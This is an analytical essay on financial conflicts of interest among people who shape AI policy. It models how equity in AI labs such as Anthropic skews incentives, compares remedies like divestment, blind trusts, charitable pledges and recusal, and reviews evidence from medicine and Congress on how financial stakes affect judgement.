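# Severing financial stakes in AI companies: whether divestment, blind trusts, charitable vehicles and recusal change the incentives of people who shape AI policy

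## What counts as a financial stake in an AI lab, and how to calculate it

A conflict of interest arises when someone who makes or influences a decision stands to gain or lose by it. In AI policy, the usual source is equity in the labs, the handful of companies that develop the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Lab shares have made many people rich, and some of them also write rules for the labs, test their models, argue in public about how tightly governments should regulate them, or decide which groups get money for such work. Others who do this work are married to a shareholder or employed by a charity that depends on lab shares for funding. The size of these stakes became easier to see in November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes,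 2026).

Someone who shapes AI policy and owns shares in an AI company may want other people's trust, or want to trust their own judgement. They can sell the shares, hand them to a trustee, give them to charity, or keep them and stay out of certain decisions. These remedies leave quite different incentives, and comparing them requires a few definitions and some simple arithmetic.

### Four roles in which a stake matters

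Government officials have the most direct power over a lab's value, because they draft, enforce or block the rules. The main US criminal statute on their conflicts of interest, *18 U.S.C. § 208*, bars an executive branch employee from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular government matter that will affect the employee's own financial interests (Office of Government Ethics). It also covers the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, an organisation the employee serves and a prospective employer. The best-known case in AI is David Sacks, who became the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks gave up holdings in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but Michigan Public (2025) reported that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI. This was lawful because the White House had waived the ethics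 restrictions, a decision the Office of Senator Warren (2025) highlighted in a letter about his time in the post.

Evaluators test a lab's models or review its safety claims, often as employees and sometimes from outside. Their findings can delay or stop a release. In *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, Scholl (2024) pointed out that nearly all lab staff, including those who decide whether a new model is safe to release, receive a large part of their pay in shares. Those shares would probably lose value if the lab stopped releasing models, so staff evaluators stand to lose a great deal of money by warning that a model is unsafe. Scholl proposes paying them in cash instead.

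The best reply, raised by one reader in the discussion of Scholl's post, is that evaluators should have as much to lose as everyone else. A warning that loses the evaluator money is more believable, and colleagues may listen more readily to one of their own. (The reader still favored cash.) The reply has some merit inside a company. It works badly outside one, because many people already take warnings about catastrophe for a kind of marketing and cannot tell which statements hurt the company. It also applies only once someone has given a warning, while the stake influences evaluators earlier, when they are still deciding whether there is anything to warn about.

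Policy advocates are the researchers, writers and lobbyists who try to persuade officials and the public. They rely on credibility rather than formal power, and the federal statute does not cover them while they hold no government post. A financial stake may influence what they argue for, and it gives listeners a reason to discount even sound arguments. The loss of credibility is especially damaging in a field where few officials can check technical claims themselves.

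Grantmakers decide which of these people have jobs. A grantmaker with lab shares could favour the lab by never funding its critics, and outsiders would not see the rejected applications. Applicants may also soften their criticism, even if the funder would not have minded it.

One person can hold several of these roles over time. Holden Karnofsky helped build the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, once sat on OpenAI's board, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He moved from grantmaking to policy work. Fortune (2025) reported that by February 2025 he was working at Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's protocols for managing the risks of powerful models.

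### The forms a stake takes

A stake is anything a person gains or loses when a lab's value changes. This is fairly close to the legal idea. In *18 U.S.C. § 208*, the Office of Government Ethics warns against confusing an asset with a financial interest, which is the possibility of gain or loss from a particular matter. Someone with a large holding may therefore have only a small interest in a matter that would barely affect it.

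Vested shares are the simple case, because the holder owns them outright. Unvested shares and restricted stock units are promised to employees who stay long enough. The Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024) on corporate employment says that the potential conflict begins when the employee receives the promise and ends if the employee leaves and forfeits the shares. It is reasonable to count these shares at their market value multiplied by the chance that the employee stays until they vest. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should behave, wrote that he planned to accept equity and reconsider later. He acknowledged that the shares he would get by staying would give him a conflict in the meantime.

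Options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, rise and fall by larger percentages than the shares. Suppose an employee can buy at $60 a share that trades at $100. The option is worth $40 if exercised now. If the share falls to $90, a shareholder loses 10% and the option holder loses 25%, because the option is then worth $30. A short sale (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less) is also a stake, but one that gains value when the share price falls. The assets volume of *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024) treats it like any other financial interest in the company.

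Some people hold lab shares indirectly. *Conflicts of Interests Considerations* (2024), the volume on private investment funds in the same series, treats an investor in a venture fund as having an interest in whatever the fund owns. A manager's share of the profits, called carried interest, counts in the same way. Someone with 2% of a fund that owns $200 million of lab shares therefore has a $4 million stake, which can grow without their doing anything if the fund is still buying. Shares in a parent company count too. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, so Alphabet's shareholders have a stake in a lab, though the rest of Alphabet's business dilutes it.

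For US officials, a spouse's shares count as their own. But if the spouse owns no equity and receives only a salary or fixed bonus, the Office of Government Ethics limits the criminal bar to matters that would affect the spouse's job, pay or benefits. The official may still have to step aside, or get permission to continue, if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality.

Pledged shares are the form of stake most likely to mislead, because some pledges are legally binding and others are not. Anthropic's seven cofounders have promised to give away 80% of their personal equity, but Canelakes found that the company's own stock market filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The founders still own the shares until they transfer them. By contrast, an Anthropic employee commenting on Carlsmith's essay described a legally binding pledge to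 give half of their own equity to charity.

The last form is a grant funded by lab shares. The recipient may never have owned any shares, but their budget can still rise and fall with the lab's value.

### Personal, charitable and funding stakes

A stake's effect on incentives depends on who would get the money. A personal stake is money that the holder or their household could spend. A charitable stake is money that the holder can no longer spend but that would go to causes they care about. A funding stake is an organisation's dependence on grants whose size rises and falls with a lab's share price.

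Someone who has devoted a career to a cause, and expects lab shares to pay for it, has a strong reason to want the shares to do well. Carlsmith gave the potential for donations as one reason for not turning down equity casually, alongside security, freedom and the ability to help his family. Yet people tend to treat charitable stakes as harmless, and the US statute does not count money already given to a charity as an interest unless the giver is also an officer, director, trustee or employee of the charity.

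Funding stakes have become very large in a short time. Canelakes quotes an estimate that Anthropic's charitable commitments were worth $156 billion at about $95 a share. The estimate includes the company's own fund, employees' pledged shares and the company's match, but not the founders' pledges. At the closing price four days later, on November 23, the same commitments were worth about $144 billion. Perhaps not much of that will go to AI policy groups, but the groups that hope for some of it now have an interest in the share price.

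Government rules already recognise something close to a funding stake. The eCFR's *§ 2635.403 Prohibited financial interests* counts unpaid service as an officer or trustee of a nonprofit as a financial interest. In its example, an employee of the agency that manages public land is the unpaid vice president of a foundation that keeps wild horses there, and the foundation's costs depend on federal grazing policy. The agency may require the employee to resign from the foundation before taking a policy job.

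### The arrangements, and five tests for them

Severing a stake means ensuring that changes in the lab's value no longer affect the person. People use or propose the following arrangements to do this.

- Divestment means selling, forfeiting or giving away an asset so that the holder no longer owns it.
- A blind trust has an independent trustee who manages and trades the assets without telling the owner what the trust holds.
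- A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity that legally owns the gift, while the donor recommends how to invest it and where to grant it.
- A matched pledge is an employee's promise of shares to charity, to which the employer adds shares of its own.
- A private foundation is a charity that one donor, family or company usually funds and controls, under stricter US tax rules than a public charity faces.
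- Recusal means staying out of a decision in which one has a stake, while keeping the stake.
- A waiver is official permission to take part in a decision despite a stake.
- Disclosure means telling others about a stake, again while keeping it.

Divesting does not always sever a person's stake in a lab. Someone who gives shares to a donor-advised fund has divested, since the charity that runs the fund now owns them. But if the fund keeps the shares and the donor cares about the grants, the donor still loses out when the lab's value falls. After a stock market listing, insiders usually face a lock-up, during which they may not sell or transfer their shares. For most Anthropic holders it lasts up to 180 days from November 2026, and for the cofounders up to 365, so some people who would like to divest at the end of 2026 cannot.

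Five tests bring out how the arrangements differ:

1. Does the lab's value still affect the person?
2. Does the person keep control of the asset?
3. Does the person know what the arrangement holds?
4. Can the person undo it?
5. Can an outsider check it?

Whether the stake has gone depends only on whether the lab's value still affects the person. The other tests mostly concern how much good an arrangement can do while some stake remains. Control matters because a person who decides when to sell, or how to vote the shares, can act on what they learn at work. Hiding the holdings from the person helps only if they really don't know what they own, and someone who put only Anthropic shares into a trust last month has a good idea of what it holds today. A holder who can take back a promise still has a stake equal to what they would gain by taking it back, which for the Anthropic founders is the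 full value of the shares. An arrangement that outsiders can't verify may greatly improve the person's own judgement but do little for anyone who has to decide whether to trust it.

### The calculation

The size of a stake depends on how much the person holds, how much of it tax would take, and how much they care about the part that goes to charity:

weighted stake = k × P + w × C

P is the market value of the shares whose proceeds the holder or household could still spend, and k is the fraction they would keep after tax. C is the value of lab shares set aside for charity, and w is what a charitable dollar is worth to the holder relative to a personal one. Multiplying the weighted stake by the expected percentage change in the lab's value gives the holder's gain or loss, expressed as the equivalent in after-tax personal dollars.

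The base case is a person who holds $10 million of lab shares, none of it set aside for charity. The shares cost almost nothing to acquire, so nearly the whole sale price is taxable gain. With an illustrative tax rate of 37%, k is 0.63 and the weighted stake is 0.63 × $10 million, or $6.3 million. If the government passed a rule that lowered the lab's value by 10%, the holder would lose 10% of $6.3 million, or $630,000. The shares would fall by $1 million, but $370,000 of that would have gone to tax.

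A 10% move is not unusual for these shares. By Canelakes's figures, Anthropic closed at $97.17 on its first day of trading and at $87.64 on its third, a fall of 9.8%. If the rule is uncertain, the expected change is the size of the move multiplied by the rule's probability. A 30% chance of a 10% fall is therefore an expected fall of 3%, or $189,000 for the holder.

To work out what a price change does, k should be one minus the tax rate on the next dollar of gain, even for people who paid a substantial amount for their shares. Suppose the same $10 million of shares had cost $4 million. A sale would leave $7.78 million after tax. If the shares fell to $9 million, a sale would leave $7.15 million. The holder still loses $630,000 from the $1 million fall, so k is 0.63, not 0.78.

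Estimating w is the hard part, because only the holder can know it, and even the holder may not know it well. It is zero for someone with no interest in what the charity does, and may be close to 1 for someone who has given to the cause they think most important in the world. It should rarely go above 1, since a person who preferred charitable dollars to personal ones could give the personal ones away.

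The choice of w can reverse the result. Suppose our holder moves half the shares, $5 million, into a charitable account that stays invested in the lab. If w is zero, the loss from the rule drops to $315,000. If w is 0.5, the loss is $565,000, only slightly less than before the gift. If w is 1, it rises to $815,000, because the charity pays no tax on the shares and their full value goes to the cause. Such a gift leaves the weighted stake unchanged when w equals k, here 0.63, and increases it when w is higher. An employer's match adds to C, which also increases the stake.

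People who own shares in several labs should do the calculation separately for each lab, because a rule may hurt one and help another. Someone who owns shares only in Anthropic, for example, could profit from a requirement that falls harder on OpenAI. So a stake may give its holder an incentive to support a particular kind of regulation.

The formula doesn't cover funding stakes, which belong to organisations. A rough equivalent is the organisation's budget, times the fraction that comes from lab-backed funders, times the expected fall in the value of lab shares. Suppose a policy group has a budget of $4 million, half of it from a funder that owns only lab shares. If those shares fell 10% and the funder cut its grants in proportion, the group would lose $200,000, enough to fund one job or possibly two.

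Under US law, the dollar amount is immaterial once a matter has a real possibility of affecting the interest (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). The Office of Government Ethics reads the statute as requiring an official who owns shares to stay out of a matter that directly affects the company, even if the share price would not move. Small holdings of publicly traded shares can be exempt, but private shares and options do not qualify for those exemptions. Size does matter when an agency considers a waiver. The Code of Federal Regulations' *5 C.F.R. Subpart C* lists the dollar value of the interest, including the predictable change in the stock's market value, among the factors to weigh. A rule that ignores size suits a criminal law because officials have to be able to follow it without detailed calculations. But a person deciding how much to give up, or an outsider deciding how far to discount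 an argument, is better off knowing whether the sum is $600 or $600,000.

### What the formula leaves out

Salary is the most obvious omission. Someone earning $500,000 a year in cash who is out of work for a year loses $315,000 after tax at the same 37%, which is half the loss in the base case. Scholl's proposal to pay evaluators in cash would not remove this incentive. Carlsmith made the same point in reply, noting that people may keep quiet to protect a salary as well as a shareholding. Future jobs are another omission, because an official or advocate with no shares may hope to work at a lab one day.

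Friendships and standing can also bias people. An Anthropic employee with equity, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, admitted to being biased "in a ton of ways" and named the social environment, a stable high-status job, a reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the appeal of being in the know. In this employee's view, the share price contributed almost nothing by comparison. Another reader replied that people do not notice everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is poor evidence of not being moved by it. That is a good point, but it applies equally to the employee's account of the other pressures. If those pressures really are larger, selling every share removes only the smaller part of the problem, though it is the part a person can remove quickly, unless a lock-up prevents the sale.

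Karnofsky went further. Before he joined Anthropic, he wrote that it would make little difference if his wife sold her shares, since he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president. His point about appearances is hard to dispute, but he seems to understate how much selling would change the couple's incentives, because a household that owned no lab shares would have far less to lose from a rule that halved the lab's value.

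The formula also leaves out how much influence the holder has over the rule. The base-case holder loses $630,000 if the rule passes, but may have little power to stop it. If the holder is an advocate whose opposition would lower the rule's chances by one percentage point, the expected gain from opposing it is 1% of $630,000, or $6,300. If opposition would lower the chances by only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected gain is $630, and few people would knowingly risk their reputation for that. An official who can block the rule alone has close to the full $630,000 at stake in that decision, and an evaluator whose report decides whether a model goes on sale may too.

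The advocate's stake can bias their judgment even if they have little influence over the rule. They lose the whole $630,000 if the rule passes, whoever is responsible for it, so they have a strong reason to hope that the rule is unnecessary. That hope affects which studies they find convincing and how hard they check a convenient number, even if they never decide to cheat or estimate their own influence. Uncertainty makes the bias worse, and the evidence about AI risk is very ambiguous. One of Carlsmith's readers observed that "even honorable humans tend to be vulnerable to rationalization amidst such ambiguity". A hundred advocates who hold similar shares and lean the same way can also shift a debate that none of them could shift alone. Most of the data on how strong this bias is in practice comes from studies of doctors and legislators.

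## Whether financial stakes change judgement: evidence from medicine and legislatures

People who favour a company are more likely to own its shares, so a correlation between holdings and opinions does not show that selling the shares would change anyone's opinion. An advocate who already thinks Anthropic is unusually careful may take a job there, accept equity and go on making the same argument. Another may hold both the shares and the opinion because they have spent ten years among people who work at AI labs.

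People who own shares in AI labs could favour light regulation more often than non-owners even if money influenced nobody's views. Suppose 100 people write about AI policy, half of them favour light regulation, and none formed their view because of money. If 60% of those who favour light regulation own lab shares, and only 20% of the others do, then 30 of the 40 owners (75%) favour light regulation, compared with 20 of the 60 non-owners (33%). That gap could be mistaken for strong evidence of bias, but the owners' opinions would stay the same if they all sold their shares.

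Medical researchers, who have studied this problem most, usually report such gaps as ratios. A risk ratio divides one percentage by the other, here 75% by 33%, which gives 2.25. An odds ratio divides the owners' odds (30 to 10, or 3) by the non-owners' odds (20 to 40, or 0.5), which gives 6. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Odds ratios are always further from 1 than risk ratios, sometimes much further, so an odds ratio of 6 does not mean "six times as often". The 95% confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, and if it includes 1, chance could explain the result.

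### Sponsors, investigators and trial results

Companies pay for many of the trials that test their own products. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies reported results favourable to the product 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51).

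The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard quality checks, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets the treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often. A company can also influence a result before the trial begins by comparing its treatment with a weak rival, which a checklist of methods may not catch. Sponsorship resembles what section 1 called a funding stake, so this evidence tells us less about people who own shares.

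Investigators with personal ties to a company often run trials that the company funds, which makes the effects of ties and funding difficult to separate. *The ties that bind*, a 2017 BMJ editorial, gave this overlap as one reason why earlier studies of investigators' ties had conflicted. In *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017) took a random sample of 195 drug trials from 2013 and searched for payments from the drug's maker to the first and last authors. Trials succeeded 78% of the time when either author had a tie and 52% of the time when neither did. After adjustment for who funded the trial, the odds ratio for success with a tie was 3.57 (1.7 to 7.7), and adjusting for the trial's size, design and specialty barely changed it.

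That estimate combines all financial ties, and only 10% of the investigators owned stock, while 39% had consulting or advisory payments. *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) is the best attempt to separate shares from fees. It covers 509 trials from three leading medical journals. In 81 of the trials, at least one author owned stock in the funding company, and 75% of those trials had a favourable outcome, compared with about 40% of the rest. After adjustment for other ties and the source of funding, the odds ratio for a favourable outcome was 3.53 (1.59 to 7.86) for stock, 0.89 (0.48 to 1.64) for personal fees and 0.79 (0.32 to 1.96) for employment by the company.

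A plausible reason for the difference is that a successful trial can raise the share price, whereas a consultant has usually earned the fee whatever the result. But the ties overlap heavily, since 76% of company-funded trials had an author employed by the funder, and companies often pay employees partly in stock. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado advise caution about any model that tries to separate such ties. Causation may also run the other way, because people who have seen encouraging early data have a good reason to keep their shares.

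Not every study finds a link. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials in Hand Surgery* covered 178 trials and found no relationship between declared conflicts and results that favoured the funder. Large odds ratios can also describe fairly small differences. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding, which gives an odds ratio of 2.9.

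### Advice, votes and testimony

Most people in AI policy interpret evidence rather than produce it, as doctors do when they write treatment guidelines, sit on advisory committees or publish editorials. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies of four kinds of document. The risk ratios compare how often documents with and without financial conflicts recommended a drug or device.

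| Type of document | Number pooled | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| All four combined | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

The confidence interval for each type of document includes 1. The combined interval excludes 1, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. They also judged that 15 of the 21 studies dealt poorly with confounding, because those studies compared documents about different drugs or different patients. Lima, Mirza and Guyatt (2023), in *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, cite the guideline figure as a reason to remain uncertain how far, if at all, conflicts influence recommendations.

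The estimate for opinion pieces is the highest and the least precise. Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest that editorials leave authors more room for interpretation than guidelines, whose writers increasingly follow set methods. They found no difference between types of financial tie, or between documents where most authors had ties and those where only a few did, but they had little data on either question.

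Norris, Holmer and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest among Authors of Clinical Practice Guidelines*, found no relationship between authors' interests and the drugs they recommended in 13 diabetes guidelines. They counted a drug as recommended if the guideline described it as suitable for any group of patients, however small. This broad definition would have missed favouritism in how strongly a guideline recommended a drug.

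Committee votes allow a fairer comparison, because members with and without financial ties judge the same drug on the same evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, often asks committees of outside experts to vote on a company's application. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the applicant were more likely to vote in its favour than members with no ties, with an odds ratio of 1.49 (p = 0.03). For members who sat on an advisory board for the applicant alone, the odds ratio was 4.97 (p = 0.005). If members with no ties vote yes half the time, these ratios imply yes votes about 60% and 83% of the time, respectively. AJMC, a medical publication, reported that she told a later conference that an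 advisory role or an ownership stake raised favourable votes from 50% to 85%.

Members with interests in both the applicant and its competitors voted much like members with no ties (odds ratio 1.16, p = 0.48). Their incentives may have cancelled out, since approving one company's drug can hurt its rivals. Alternatively, members with ties to several companies may be the most respected experts, whom companies compete to hire, while experts who work for only one company may already like its products. The voting data are consistent with both explanations.

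Smaller studies have mostly found weaker associations. Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration*, looked at 476 votes on drugs for digestive diseases and found an odds ratio of 1.18 for a tie to the applicant (0.56 to 2.39). The sample size explains this result better than their suggestion that tighter FDA rules may have reduced industry's influence. Only 33 votes came from members with such a tie, and the interval easily includes Pham-Kanter's 1.49. The strictest rules came in 2007, but they found no ties to applicants from 2006 onwards.

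Individual votes can also shift without changing the outcome. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, studied 221 FDA meetings from 2001 to 2004. It found only a weak relationship between some conflicts and votes, and calculated that excluding the conflicted members would not have changed the results, according to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication. The group still wanted members with large conflicts excluded.

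The gap is much wider among members of the public who speak at these meetings, and they are the closest medical equivalent of policy advocates. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, reviewed 18 studies. It found mixed evidence on whether committee members' financial ties were linked to their votes, but speakers with ties were consistently more likely to testify in favour, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1.

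Much of this gap probably reflects how companies choose speakers. PharmaVoice, an industry news site, reported on an analysis in which 43% of 1,481 testimonies came from speakers who disclosed a conflict, and travel and lodging made up more than a third of what they disclosed. A drug's maker has good reason to fly in a patient who recovered on the drug. The patient would have praised it anyway, so the payment changed only who attended. In the made-up example about AI writers, selection alone produced an odds ratio of 6. A grantmaker that never funds a lab's critics can likewise change who takes part in a policy debate.

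### What happened when institutions restricted ties

The most direct evidence on severing a stake comes from studies of how people behaved after a tie was removed. *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing* (Larkin, Ang and colleagues, 2017) studied 19 US academic medical centres that limited visits by drug company sales representatives, who often brought meals or small gifts. It compared the change in prescribing among 2,126 doctors at these centres with the change among 24,593 similar doctors elsewhere. Because the study compares changes, a doctor's long-standing preference for a promoted drug affects the result only if the doctor's prescribing changed.

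Before the limits, a promoted drug had an average market share of 19.3%. The limits were associated with a fall of 1.67 percentage points (1.18 to 2.18), about 9% of the original share, and a rise of 0.84 points for drugs that companies did not promote. Enforcement seems to have mattered, since prescribing changed significantly at 8 of the 11 centres that restricted gifts, restricted access and set penalties, but at only 1 of the 7 that left out at least one of these measures.

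King, Essick and colleagues (2013) looked for a longer-term effect of gift restrictions in *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing of newly marketed psychotropic medications*. They studied prescriptions written in 2008 and 2009 by doctors who had attended one of 14 medical schools that had restricted gifts by 2004. Doctors who had trained under a restriction were less likely to choose a new stimulant over older ones (odds ratio 0.44, 0.22 to 0.88) and less likely to choose a new antipsychotic (0.25, 0.07 to 0.85). The estimate for a new antidepressant went the other way, at 1.54 (0.79 to 3.03). Two of the three results suggest that restrictions early in a career have lasting effects, but the intervals are wide, so the evidence is moderate.

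These studies make it hard to argue that ties merely follow opinions, since behaviour changed after someone else removed the tie. They do not show what happens when people sell shares, because the doctors did not own shares in the company, and sales visits gave them information and personal contact as well as free meals. The medical centres also chose when to act, and some may have changed other policies around the same time.

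The FDA's reform gives weaker evidence. Under a 2007 law, the agency generally excluded committee members with more than $50,000 in affected financial interests, including those of a spouse or minor child. Nejstgaard and colleagues note that the one study in their analysis that covered only meetings from 2008 onwards found a weaker association between conflicts and recommendations. This would be expected if large ties matter more than small ones and the rule removed the large ones. But different people were voting on different drugs, so the comparison does not show that anyone voted differently after giving up an interest.

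### Experiments that assign a stake at random

Experimenters can test the effect of a financial stake more directly by deciding who gets it. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of students the same file about a road accident. One student played the injured plaintiff and the other the defendant, and each kept more money if the settlement favoured their side. Before bargaining, they predicted what a real judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy. Plaintiffs predicted higher awards than defendants did.

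When students learned their role before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. A stake evidently affects how people read evidence, and perhaps has less effect on how they weigh evidence they have already read. An evaluator who sells lab shares after finishing a review has therefore sold too late to protect that review, though the sale should help with the next one.

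For *Valuing Peace* (2019), Jha and Shayo gave randomly chosen voters real Israeli or Palestinian financial assets before Israel's 2015 election and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. The traders became more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process. Their holdings were too small for them to gain meaningfully from any effect of their own vote on asset prices, and the researchers attribute the change mostly to greater awareness of the economic costs of conflict.

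Owning shares may also lead people to notice true things they would otherwise have missed, which complicates the case for divestment. A person with lab shares probably reads more about what regulation would cost the labs, and may know more about it as a result. But the shares give them no similar reason to study the harms of too little regulation.

### Legislators who own shares

Members of the US Congress have long been allowed to own shares in industries they regulate. They must report their holdings, so researchers can compare portfolios with votes. Tahoun and van Lent (2019), in *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy*, found that members with more of their own wealth in financial firms were more likely to vote for the 2008 bailout, which authorised up to $700 billion to rescue the financial system. Peterson and Grose (2021), in *The Private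 Interests of Public Officials*, also found a link between members' personal finances and their votes on financial regulation.

These votes resemble AI policy more closely than prescribing does, because the decision was political, the shares belonged to the people deciding, and experts disagreed about the consequences. But confounding is probably worse. A member who owned bank shares may have understood banking better or been more frightened of a collapse. Eggers and Hainmueller (2014), in *Political Capital*, also found that members invest disproportionately in local companies and in companies that contribute to their campaigns. A member who votes to help a large local employer may therefore be thinking of constituents, donors or a personal portfolio, and statistical controls can only partly separate these motives.

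In *The role of stock ownership by US members of Congress on the market for political favors*, Tahoun (2014) came closer to observing what happens when members sell their stakes. He found that members owned more stock in companies that gave to their campaigns, and that the companies tended to stop giving after the members sold. The stock and the donations seem to have been part of a relationship that ended when the members sold. But members chose when to sell, and some may have sold because the relationship was already over.

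### Which findings carry over to AI policy

The finding about exclusive ties is among the more useful, because an employee whose only large holding is Anthropic stock resembles an FDA adviser tied only to the applicant. Someone with equal stakes in several labs has less reason to favour one of them, but would still lose money from a rule that lowers the value of every lab. The FDA advisers with ties to competitors were voting on one company's drug, so their reassuring record is weak evidence of how people with similar ties would vote on rules for a whole industry.

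Bias can probably distort judgement more in AI policy than in medicine, because claims about AI policy are harder to test. Researchers name a drug trial's main outcome in advance and eventually report a number. But a claim that some licensing rule would slow safety research by two years, or that a model is safe enough to release, may never be tested. Most writing about AI policy is more like medical opinion pieces, where the estimated association was largest, than like guidelines. That estimate ranges from 0.91 to 7.55, so it is a reason for suspicion but too imprecise to apply to AI policy.

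The stakes in AI are also far larger. The conflicts that Khan and colleagues recorded were most often worth between $10,000 and $49,999, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* bars editorials by authors with more than $10,000 in relevant interests. The person in section 1 with $10 million of lab shares holds 200 times the FDA's $50,000 ceiling. Bias probably grows with the size of the stake, but not necessarily in proportion. Doctors responded to gifts worth a few dollars, which suggests that friendliness and habit cause some of the bias, and medical researchers have not measured how bias grows with sums this large.

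People can be poor judges of whether their own financial ties influence them. *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2011) cites a survey in which 7% of guideline authors thought their ties to industry influenced their own conclusions, while 19% thought such ties influenced their colleagues.

For an outsider, it matters less whether the stake caused the opinion. Suppose an adviser with no ties endorses 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, which makes an endorsement four times as likely for a good proposal. If a tie multiplies the odds of endorsement by 1.49, as for FDA members tied only to the applicant, the adviser endorses 86% of good proposals and 27% of bad ones. An endorsement is then 3.2 times as likely for a good proposal, so it is still fairly informative. With the 4.97 that Pham-Kanter found for members of the applicant's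 advisory boards, the figures are 95% and 55%, and an endorsement is only 1.7 times as likely for a good proposal. But opposition from this adviser is about nine times as likely for a bad proposal as for a good one, compared with four times for an adviser with no ties. A lab shareholder who supports a rule that would cost them money therefore deserves extra attention, provided the rule doesn't hurt a competitor more.

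This discount applies whether the money changed the adviser's mind or the company chose an adviser who already agreed with it. Selling the shares removes only the bias that the money caused. Someone who joined a lab because they believed in it will probably still believe in it after selling, so listeners who immediately restore full trust are making a mistake. The restriction studies suggest that money and contact do cause some bias, but they measured the effects of sales visits and small gifts. The size of the effect for a large shareholding is unknown, though I expect it is larger.

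## Selling or giving up the shares

Many holders of lab shares have to wait months before they can sell, and then owe a large tax bill. Some later buy back part of their stake by accident.

### What the holder owns and can transfer

A holder should first list vested shares, unvested awards and options separately, along with anything held by a spouse or through a fund. The holder can sell only vested shares, including those bought by exercising options.

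Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private, because the company's agreements with staff usually require its consent to any transfer. Employees often have to wait for a tender offer, in which buyers offer to purchase many employees' shares at one price. *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (Bloomberg Law, February 2026) described one such plan. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*, outside investors would buy shares from current and former staff with at least a year's service.

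Nine months later, the stock market listing valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, more than four times its February valuation. Shares worth $10 million at the listing would have sold for a little over $2.3 million in February, though the exact figure depends on how many new shares the company issued in between. People who sold early to protect their independence gave up large gains, which they could not have known at the time. Anyone who kept a stake of that size while working on AI policy saw their household become several million dollars richer over those nine months.

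### When Anthropic's shareholders can sell

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, above the $83 offer price, and have swung widely since. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports a low of $73.85 the following week. On December 4 the price reached $124.17, then fell to $114.44 the same morning, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. A holding worth $10 million at the offer price would have risen from $8.9 million at the November low to $15 million at the December 4 peak, in less than two weeks.

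Such holdings are common at Anthropic. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, puts the combined equity of its roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. The average is a poor guide to a typical employee's stake, since early staff probably own much more than recent hires.

The lock-up ends in stages. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) lists the main dates from the prospectus, the legal document that describes the offering.

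| From | Further shares that holders may sell |
|---|---|
| First day of trading | up to 315 million |
| December 15, 2026 | up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | up to 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

The first release was for current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. The filing capped it at 10% of the group's locked-up securities, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). If the company applied that cap evenly, someone with $10 million of shares could have sold about $1 million on the first day.

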